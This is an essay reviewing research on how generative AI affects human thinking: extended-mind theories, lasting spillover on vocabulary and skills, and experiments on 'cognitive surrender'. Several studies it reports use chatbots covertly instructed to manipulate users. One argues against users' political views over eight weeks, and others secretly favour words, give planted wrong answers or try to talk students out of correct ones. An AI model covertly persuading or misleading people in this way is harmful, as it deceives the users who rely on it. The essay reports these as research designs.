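Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things*, argue that theories built around passive tools like Otto's notebook do not capture what generative AI does. They begin with a conversation at a conference. Someone says the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is too... and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and she accepts it as the word for her own opinion.

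"Midtended" creation falls between what a person intends from within and what she produces by extending herself with tools. The term comes from *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024). Under a 2025 definition, a person's work is midtended when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of how she intentionally produces it and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship.

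Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo then describe two dimensions. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the system's contributions mix with the person's own. They class an exchange as conversation when ChatGPT returns whole sentences or paragraphs in response to a prompt. Midtended creation starts at a finer grain, for example when software suggests the next word as the person types and she accepts or changes it. At the deepest level, a device would connect directly to her brain.

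By this standard, most of the assisted survey answers that researchers have found in chat histories are not midtended, because they come from ordinary exchanges with ChatGPT. The idea applies better to a keyboard or word processor that completes an open-ended answer as the participant writes it. Chat histories would not show this kind of help, and the participant might not think of it as using AI.

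A sense of authorship is weak evidence of who did the work, though. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo mention a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's movements. The stroke may feel entirely like her own even though the racket partly shaped it. They also acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness or fear that their own work would be worse. Clifford and Jerit noted that some people even take credit for trivia answers they have looked up.

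### Mutual regulation

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, set a more demanding standard. They argue that extending the mind with AI requires "co-regulation", in which person and AI constrain each other. The person sets goals, interprets context and makes value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and combines information quickly. They want explicit limits on what people delegate, such as requirements that the AI justify its answers, indicate uncertainty and draw on varied sources. They think checking the final answer is not enough, partly because of "System 0", the idea that AI influences what people attend to before they start to deliberate.

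This nearly reverses the condition of automatic endorsement. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he doesn't question it, whereas Gutoreva and colleagues want people to keep questioning. Their standard is a sensible aim for designers but less convincing as a definition of what belongs to a mind, because people have many prejudices they never regulate, and those are still part of their minds.

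This regulation is also hard to measure. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. On yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, someone who copies every answer from the AI reaches the maximum of 1 bit per question without regulating anything. Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, which would expose the copying. But someone who ignores the AI completely could also diverge from it, so a researcher would need to see how the person and the AI responded to each other.

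### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa think the idea of an extended mind rests on a mistake. They ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and give what they take to be Clark's answer, that it was coupled to the mathematician.

They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding that an object is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with her. Nerve cells make muscles contract, but they are not part of the muscles. Similarly, ChatGPT may cause a participant to reach an answer without being part of her thinking. A closer connection would not make it part of her thinking either. A person could carry a rock everywhere, use it often and trust it completely, and it still would not be part of her memory.

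Adams and Aizawa hold that whether a process counts as thinking depends on what kind of process it is, and they propose two distinguishing features. First, thinking involves representations that have meaning in their own right. A thought about a tree doesn't depend on convention for its meaning, whereas a stop sign and the words in Otto's notebook do. Second, thinking follows particular regularities, such as the psychological laws of memory. People tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, but a notebook preserves them all equally well. Adams and Aizawa doubt that a "brain-tool science" could find comparable laws for people combined with string, rocks and DVD players.

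In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), Adams and Aizawa accepted that minds could extend beyond the head but argued that nobody had shown that they do.

Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They pointed out that brains could process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and enable people to drive cars, while consumer electronics could not. Computers now do all of these things. The objection still stands, because computers may do them differently from brains, and the text an LLM produces may still get its meaning from people. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, who give AI a much larger role in human thought, agree with Adams and Aizawa that the meaning of its output is derived.

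Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replied with a joke of his own, in which a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks there is a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. This is absurd too, but nobody concludes that the neuron is not part of the monkey's mind, because a part of something that thinks does not have to think itself. Clark says that coupling was never supposed to make the notebook itself "cognitive". The conditions in the 1998 article were meant to separate the parts of a thinking system from things the system merely uses. He adds that coupling matters inside the head as well, since a neuron's nature does not settle which thinker it belongs to.

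Clark's reply answers the pencil example by showing that a part need not think by itself, but it doesn't show that reliable access and trust are enough to turn a tool into a part. He says that he and Chalmers were guided by intuitions about how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. Someone could agree that Otto depends on his notebook and still hold that it only supports his thinking. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that this is the view of embedded cognition. It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between the two views, because both predict that Otto will get lost without his notebook.

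Clark and Chalmers partly concede that the choice is about concepts. They decline to argue over the standard use of "belief". Instead, they say that people *ought* to use the word in a way that includes Otto, because the wider notion explains more.

### What researchers can study either way

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a neurologist who wants to know how far his Alzheimer's disease has progressed will still ask him to put it away. This is consistent with their view, since they describe the mental resources that people carry everywhere in their brains and bodies as interesting in their own right.

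Even if Adams and Aizawa are right that the notebook is only a tool, a social worker deciding whether Otto can live alone should still watch him use it. She can do so without deciding whether the notebook is part of his mind.

The doubts about a brain-tool science don't rule out such studies. A health service can measure how well British adults answer questions about fevers with a particular chatbot, even if no law of psychology covers every person with every tool. But the doubts are a good reason not to assume the result will hold for a different chatbot. Margondai and colleagues think the important questions are what a person and an AI can achieve together and how relying on the AI affects the person when she works alone. A study could address either question, depending on its estimand, which the extended mind thesis can't determine.

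The thesis matters more for whose answer it is and for how researchers should treat the person who gives it. If a chatbot that someone has relied on for years is part of her mind, then forbidding it in a test is more like testing her when she is half asleep than like taking away a crib sheet. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Researchers might then need a better reason to take the tool away, though they could still have a good one, as the neurologist does. They should also be slow to call the resulting score her true ability.

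The thesis matters less for opinions than it seems to. Inga heard about the exhibition from a friend, and nobody doubts that the belief she formed was her own. Whichever theory is right, a respondent who was persuaded by ChatGPT's arguments has an opinion of her own, while one who merely ticked the option it recommended does not. A pollster could often tell the two apart by asking them again a week later, without ChatGPT, what they think and why.

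## If most people use AI, is there still an unaided baseline?

If a pollster returns after a week and rules out ChatGPT, the respondent will answer unaided, but her earlier conversation with ChatGPT may still shape her answer. The same is true of anyone who uses chatbots at home and then takes part in a study. A psychologist can prevent them from getting help during the study by testing them in a supervised laboratory with their phone locked away, but years of using ChatGPT may already have changed their vocabulary, knowledge or patience.

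An unaided baseline can mean how people perform today without help, whatever their past use of LLMs, or how the same people would perform without help if LLMs had never existed. For example, adults might average 54% on a health quiz taken without help in a laboratory, but would have averaged 50% in a world without LLMs. The 4-point difference is the spillover from LLMs to unaided performance. Researchers can measure the 54% directly but cannot observe the 50%. Testing people who still avoid chatbots is a poor substitute, because they probably differ from users in age, education and other ways.

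Most of the evidence is about residual spillover, which comes from past exposure to LLMs. Less is known about anticipatory spillover, which comes from suspecting that AI is present, and normative spillover, which comes from new ideas about what is acceptable.

### Words that people pick up

Some of the best evidence comes from speech. Someone who says "delve" in an unscripted conversation has probably made the word part of their vocabulary, whereas a writer may simply have pasted it into an essay. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used this difference to look for AI's lasting influence on language in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since extended their data to April 2026 and now analyse 824,634 podcast episodes that their software classified as spontaneous conversation.

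To find the words ChatGPT favours, the team had GPT models polish human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. For each word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose frequency had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mix estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than its control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13. When the team repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates from before ChatGPT, these words did not become more common on average.

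The effect was weaker elsewhere. "Delve" rose by only 9% in a general sample of podcasts and fell by 7% in sports podcasts. By the final six months of data, it had fallen to 15% below its control in science and technology and 35% below in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once people associated it with AI, while newer GPT models also used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" remained more common than before.

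The podcasts don't show who used ChatGPT, so a host might have picked up "delve" from an article or another host. In an experiment on direct influence, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 noticed the pattern. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice for a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest such changes can last for months.

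*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found more LLM-style words, such as "significant", in talks at machine-learning conferences. This is weaker evidence of spillover because speakers often prepare their talks, possibly with ChatGPT's help.

### Skills after the help has gone

Several teams have tested whether people perform worse on their own after using AI. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,100 Prolific workers. In one, participants thought of unusual uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. For the first three objects, they were given a list of ideas from an LLM, strategies for finding ideas, or no help. Everyone then played Snake for a minute before trying a new object alone. In the other, participants looked for a word that linked three others ("book" links "shelf",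 "log" and "worm"), at first with answers, hints or no help.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away without warning for the last three.

Two other teams waited longer before testing people without AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports on 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with AI either allowed or forbidden. They then tested all the students without AI.

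| Study | When people worked without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, unusual uses | After about a minute | Less original after strategies, no significant difference after ideas |
| Kumar and colleagues, linking words | After about a minute | 10.6 points less accurate after hints, no significant difference after answers |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | At once | Solved 57% of problems, compared with 74% for people who never had AI |
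| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | At once | Solved 71%, compared with 77% |
| *When ChatGPT is gone* | On days 7 and 30 | Creativity back at its starting level, ideas still more alike |
| Contractor and Reyes | At once, then after a week | Test scores 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 points higher |

Kumar and colleagues found that coach-like help from AI harmed people's performance, while ready-made ideas and answers made no significant difference. One would not expect this if copying from AI impaired thinking. They acknowledge that the coaching gave people more to read, which may have tired them.

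The fraction result shrank when Liu and colleagues corrected a flaw in how they excluded participants. In the first experiment, they excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the comparison favoured the group without AI. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before the AI appeared. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, and people who had used AI were no longer significantly more likely to skip problems.

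Even the 6-point gap may reflect missed practice rather than lost ability. The people without AI had just worked through 11 problems themselves, while 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. The people who mainly asked for answers did worst, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between people may have contributed.

Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent more of their time reading and searching and less writing. The gains lasted among students who had AI explain things and faded among those who had it write for them, though only 9% of AI users were in the second group. Contractor and Reyes also cite research in which senior patent lawyers worked better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant but junior ones did not, and software developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored worse on a later test. *Does generative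 AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no evidence that earlier AI access harmed performance once the assistant was gone. AI use can evidently leave people better or worse at working alone, depending partly on whether they used it to learn or to avoid learning.

Most of this evidence covers minutes, or a week at most. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) lists several studies that stopped measuring at the end of the session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one longer study in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they had used AI, declined over several weeks. But that study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom may explain the decline.

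### Doctors working without their usual AI

Colonoscopy offers evidence over a longer period. Doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. This AI is not an LLM, but its use raises the same question about what happens to a skill when people routinely have help.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed before the doctors' clinics introduced AI with 648 performed without AI afterwards. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that AI caused the fall, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes. Patients may have differed, for example, or doctors may have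 been busier.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not statistically significant. The result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

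*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors and used existing records.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that Budzyń's doctors were still using AI in some colonoscopies while doing others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Participants in behavioural research are more like Budzyń's doctors. They don't stop using ChatGPT for a month before a study, and many will have used it the same day, so even a temporary effect could be present whenever researchers test them.

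### Opinions after eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot instructed to persuade people can change their opinions during everyday use. They recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening over the next eight weeks. The other participants used the same chatbot without that instruction.

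The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month (95% confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7). At the end, some of the people with the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

The covert campaign failed partly because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the targeted users never encountered it. Even among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so passing remarks seem to persuade people only weakly.

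The 21 points come from opinions measured immediately after the conversation, so they don't show a lasting change. In a separate test, the team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The two groups differed by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. The effect of a focused conversation can therefore outlast a typical online study.

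These results count against the idea that ordinary chatbot use makes people's opinions easy to steer. They don't show how much chatbots influence people unintentionally, because everyone in the experiment used one. If chatbots shift all their users in the same direction, both groups would have shifted, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Suspected machines and changing norms

Rilla and colleagues offer no measurements of anticipatory spillover, such as how often players trust a partner less because they suspect a bot.

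The closest evidence comes from political messages. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people who thought a message came from AI were more open to the opposing side, more willing to share its arguments and less hostile towards it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by AI or by a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. The findings are compatible because people can listen more openly without changing their minds.

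A belief about AI can change behaviour, but participants in the Stanford experiments were more open, whereas Rilla and colleagues describe guardedness. Neither set of experiments shows what suspicious participants do in a trust game. In a laboratory, researchers can at least reduce this kind of spillover by letting the players meet.

Normative spillover has the weakest support. Rilla and colleagues point to education, where students and teachers disagree about when using an LLM is cheating. This disagreement does not show that the norm has shifted among research participants. Sehgal and colleagues found a steady rate of AI assistance on Prolific, which is evidence against a rapid change there.

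*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites large surveys in which high-school students' reports of academic dishonesty have hardly changed since before ChatGPT. Surveys that make admission easier have found that 20% to 34% of college students use AI to cheat. A flat rate is hard to interpret, because a student who no longer regards using ChatGPT as cheating can truthfully say that she doesn't cheat. To detect normative spillover, researchers would have to ask comparable groups repeatedly which uses they consider acceptable.

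### What data from before ChatGPT can show

Data from before late 2022 are the closest thing to a record of people without chatbots. Researchers can use them to check whether a change began before ChatGPT, which they cannot do with a survey run only in 2026. But many other things have changed since then. The pandemic disrupted schooling, panels recruited different people, and research software changed. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" became much more common in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020. They suspected that YouTube had changed its transcription software, so they transcribed every podcast themselves with a single program.

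Researchers can remove some of these influences by comparing tasks AI could easily affect with tasks it could not. Rismanchian and colleagues did this with ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot, but its graph problems require them to read and move objects on the screen. For example, if average scores fell from 60 to 52 on word problems and from 58 to 55 on graph problems, the estimated effect of AI would be (52 − 60) − (55 − 58) = −5 points. This assumes that both scores would have changed by the same amount without AI.

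In the ALEKS data, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and showed no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In a separate placement test, the response-time gap did not appear among supervised students. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would take a student from 60% correct to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

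A curriculum change would not easily make students look worse under supervision and better without it, so AI is a convincing explanation for much of this pattern. The loss of knowledge is less certain, because the estimate is based on 6,698 answers and the true fall in the odds could be from 2% to 44%. These records also begin in mid-2020, so the entire "before" period is during the pandemic. If disrupted schooling had a delayed effect on word problems in particular, it would look like an effect of ChatGPT in this comparison. The platform also did not record which students used AI.

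Old data will also become less useful as a baseline. Someone who was ten when ChatGPT came out will be eligible for adult studies by 2030, and no record will exist of how she reasoned as an adult before chatbots. Many participants in online surveys were already looking up answers, so the old data don't describe people without any tools either.

### Whether to remove spillover as noise

A researcher can discard an AI-assisted answer and ask the same person for an unaided one, but this does not remove residual spillover, because the influence is now part of what the person knows and how they speak. Excluding everyone who uses chatbots would not work either. Most Prolific workers use ChatGPT every week, so a study without them would describe an unusual minority, and even those people may have picked up words chatbots favour, such as "delve", from podcasts.

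Treating spillover as noise therefore makes less sense than treating either of Rilla's other two variants that way. If a study is about adults in 2026, people changed by AI belong in it, just as people changed by school do. Their unaided answers are accurate evidence of what they can do alone. Anticipatory spillover is a partial exception, because the researcher can often correct a participant who wrongly thinks her partner is a bot.

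However, researchers can accept that the population has changed without knowing how much or in what respect. If an experiment from 2015 gives a different result in 2026, the original finding may have been wrong, the new sample may differ, or people may reason differently after years of using chatbots. Each explanation calls for a different response, and a theorist who assumes the last one without measuring it could needlessly revise a sound theory. Changes can also reverse. A model of English speech that treated the popularity of "delve" in early 2024 as permanent would have been wrong within two years.

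## How would theories of reasoning in psychology have to change?

People now often interrupt their own reasoning to ask a chatbot, whether or not chatbots have changed how they reason alone. Psychologists developed their main theories of reasoning to explain what goes on inside one person's head. They have to decide whether asking a chatbot is a new kind of thinking or just a new way of taking advice.

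### Fast and slow thinking

According to dual-process theory, people think in two ways. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised these terms in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people first think of 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The correct answer is 5p. On the usual account, System 1 produces the answer 10p, and people reach 5p if they notice that something is wrong and use System 2 to work it out. The puzzle is part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people question a tempting answer.

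Dual-process theory had critics long before ChatGPT. Evans and Stanovich (2013) answered some of them by arguing that an objection to one version of the theory need not apply to the others, and that experiments, ability tests and brain research all support the basic distinction. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argued that there is no solid evidence that some answers require deliberation, and that theorists have not properly explained how people switch to it from intuition. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, went further, saying that the two systems "do not exist". Anyone who adds a third system to the theory has to deal with these problems and also explain when people switch to the new system.

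### A third system

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose such an addition. They object that dual-process theories assume all thinking happens in the brain, which they call the "brain-bound cognition assumption". Their Tri-System Theory adds System 3, artificial cognition that they define as external to the brain, automated, data-driven, and dynamic, meaning that it responds to the person using it. They describe six routes from a question to an answer, shown here with the bat-and-ball puzzle.

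| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 produces the answer | She writes 10p |
| Deliberation | She notices a conflict and uses System 2 | She checks the sum and writes 5p |
| Cognitive offloading | She uses AI for help but keeps reasoning | She sets up the equation and has ChatGPT solve it |
| Cognitive surrender | She barely thinks and adopts the AI's answer unchecked | She skims the puzzle and copies ChatGPT's answer |
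| Recursive or hybrid | AI output and her own thinking affect each other | She checks ChatGPT's method and uses it on the next puzzle |
| Autopilot | The AI's answer becomes hers with no thought at all | She pastes in the puzzle unread and submits the reply |

Autopilot is an odd thing to include in a theory of human reasoning, because the person does no reasoning. It is much the same as full delegation in an online study.

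The theory depends mainly on the difference between offloading and surrender. In offloading, people hand over part of a task and stay in charge of the rest, as they do with a calculator. In surrender, they adopt the AI's judgement as their own with minimal scrutiny. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) quotes a broader standard definition of offloading by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, which covers any physical action that changes a task so that it takes less mental work. Copying an answer from ChatGPT would count, so on that definition surrender is an extreme form of offloading rather than its opposite.

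### Experiments with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave tested their theory in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. For Study 1, they recruited 359 people through a university laboratory. About a third worked alone. The rest could use a chatbot built into the survey. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

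In Shaw and Nave's study, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. Prolific workers seek such help far less often, but Shaw and Nave gave people the chatbot and allowed them to use it.

People who consulted the chatbot followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to it also raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

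The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's effect because the planted mistakes were ones that people often make by themselves, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants consulted it and followed its advice on about 42% of puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Yet their accuracy across all the puzzles in that condition was only 14.3 points below that of people working alone. This suggests that in only about a third of the cases in which people followed the wrong advice (14.3 / 42) would they have avoided the error without the chatbot.

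Study 2 tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people. All of them had the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, 46.9% of people with unlimited time answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of those under time pressure. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, time pressure reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People under time pressure consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, slightly less than the 53.9% for people with unlimited time, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. Thirty seconds may have been too short to ask a question and read the reply.

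In Study 3, about half of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among people without payment or feedback. Even with payment and feedback, participants followed most of the wrong advice. Since they received both together, the experiment does not show which helped.

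These experiments clearly show that people's accuracy depends on the quality of the AI they consult. They are weaker evidence about how people were thinking. Shaw and Nave classified a response as surrender if someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and followed it. By this measure, 73.2% of responses to wrong advice counted as surrender. But someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it.

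Shaw and Nave classified another 19.7% of the responses as offloading because the person overrode the chatbot and answered correctly. Some of those people may have ignored it and solved the puzzle themselves, which is not offloading in the ordinary sense. When the chatbot was right, people who checked it and people who didn't usually gave the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the answers who was careful. To find out, researchers would need to record what people asked, how long they spent on the reply and whether they tested it.

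Shaw accepts some limits on what the experiments show. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), he called them "a clean demonstration" of surrender rather than a complete account of how people use AI. He advised other researchers to let participants decide whether and how to consult a real chatbot, because showing them a hypothetical AI answer is not the same.

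### When following AI is sensible

The word "surrender" suggests a failure, but Shaw and Nave say that it is not inherently irrational and may even be the best choice when an AI is better than the person at the task. Their results make it possible to estimate how good the AI would have to be. Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which the AI is right. If people kept behaving as they did in Study 1, then:

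average accuracy with access = 71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*)

Average accuracy with AI access equals the unaided score of 45.8% when *p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 0.36. Access would therefore raise average accuracy if the AI were right more than about 36% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for Study 3.

| Group | Unaided | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
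| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The threshold is higher with payment and feedback mainly because people then did much better unaided, so they had less to gain from the chatbot. These figures are rough, partly because each person in Study 3 answered only one puzzle unaided. Uncertainty about that score alone means the 53% could be from about 34% to 71%.

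An AI that is usually wrong could still help people. If they had consulted it on puzzles at random and followed it blindly, it would have had to be right more than 45.8% of the time, their own accuracy, to help. The actual threshold was lower because they rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, and perhaps because they asked when they were stuck.

Average accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the AI is right on 95 puzzles out of 100. At the Study 1 rates, access would add about 24 correct answers on those 95 and remove about 0.7 on the other five. Access would then do more harm than good only if each lost answer mattered more than 33 times as much as each gained one. If the AI were right on only 60 puzzles, that threshold would fall to less than three times. Surrender can therefore be sensible for trivia and homework but a poor way to decide the dose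 of a child's medicine, where one mistake could outweigh many small benefits.

People can also follow AI too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, which implies that they chose correctly about 64% of the time (75 − 20.8 + 9.7). Following every recommendation would have given 75%. Explanations and more detailed advice improved their results, but only because they followed the AI more. They did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

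Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose a task on which following AI would usually fail, and their chatbot got nearly all of the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it.

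Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with the chatbot answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with the chatbot must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it. Offering ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one made people consult the chatbot less and answer somewhat more accurately, but they still seldom declined to answer.

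A person who trusts a chatbot about films may have a good general policy and have met an unusually bad set of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants were not delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that the questions had been chosen so that the chatbot would fail. The researchers also tried newer models, which failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

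The near-disappearance of "I don't know" answers still matters for theories of reasoning. In many dual-process theories, a feeling of uncertainty or conflict prompts people to deliberate. If a fluent answer removes that feeling, people may stop thinking without ever deciding that the AI is reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't show whether this happened or whether people simply trusted the chatbot.

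Whether trust is sensible also depends on whether people can learn when it is misplaced. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an LLM. On the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it tried to talk everyone out of a correct answer they were very sure of. When students had learned the correct answer after each question, the LLM succeeded with 67% of those it had previously helped and 21% of those it had misled. Without that feedback, it succeeded with 38% and 48% respectively, not a significant difference.

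In everyday life, people often get no such feedback. A parent who follows ChatGPT's advice about a fever may never find out whether it was right, since most fevers pass anyway. She could keep following it on a subject where it falls below the break-even point. A theory of reasoning with AI therefore needs to explain how people judge an adviser's reliability, as well as how they reach an answer.

### System 0

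Tri-System Theory mostly describes someone who has a question and decides whether to consult AI. A rival idea, System 0, describes AI that affects people before that decision. Massimo Chiriatti, Giuseppe Riva and their colleagues proposed it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. Riva describes it as an invisible layer that filters and ranks information before System 1 or System 2 processes it. For example, a parent who searches for "child fever" may see an AI summary at the top of the results. The AI has selected which facts to show her, although she never chose to consult it.

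In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that System 0 explains more than Tri-System Theory does. All four helped introduce System 0, so they are not neutral judges. They point out that AI increasingly operates in the background of search engines, maps and health apps, so people who deliberately open a chatbot are no longer typical. The last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues gives this concern some support. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the time when the AI's answer appeared automatically, compared with 35% when they saw no AI answer. However, this result looks much like the one for advice that people requested, so it doesn't show that unrequested advice works through a different system.

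Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also argue that Tri-System Theory contradicts itself, because people can surrender only to something outside themselves, so an AI they surrender to can't be a system of their own mind. This is a problem for the name "System 3" more than for the theory, because Shaw and Nave explicitly place System 3 outside the self. System 0, by contrast, is supposed to become part of the mind when people habitually rely on it and trust it. That claim requires some version of the extended mind thesis.

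Another argument for System 0 is that AI can keep affecting people's reasoning after they stop using it. In an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI and repeated its bias when they later worked alone. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite this result and think Tri-System Theory cannot easily predict it, because surrender ends when the consultation does. But in Shaw and Nave's recursive route, repeated exposure to AI can change people's intuitions, so the finding is compatible with both theories.

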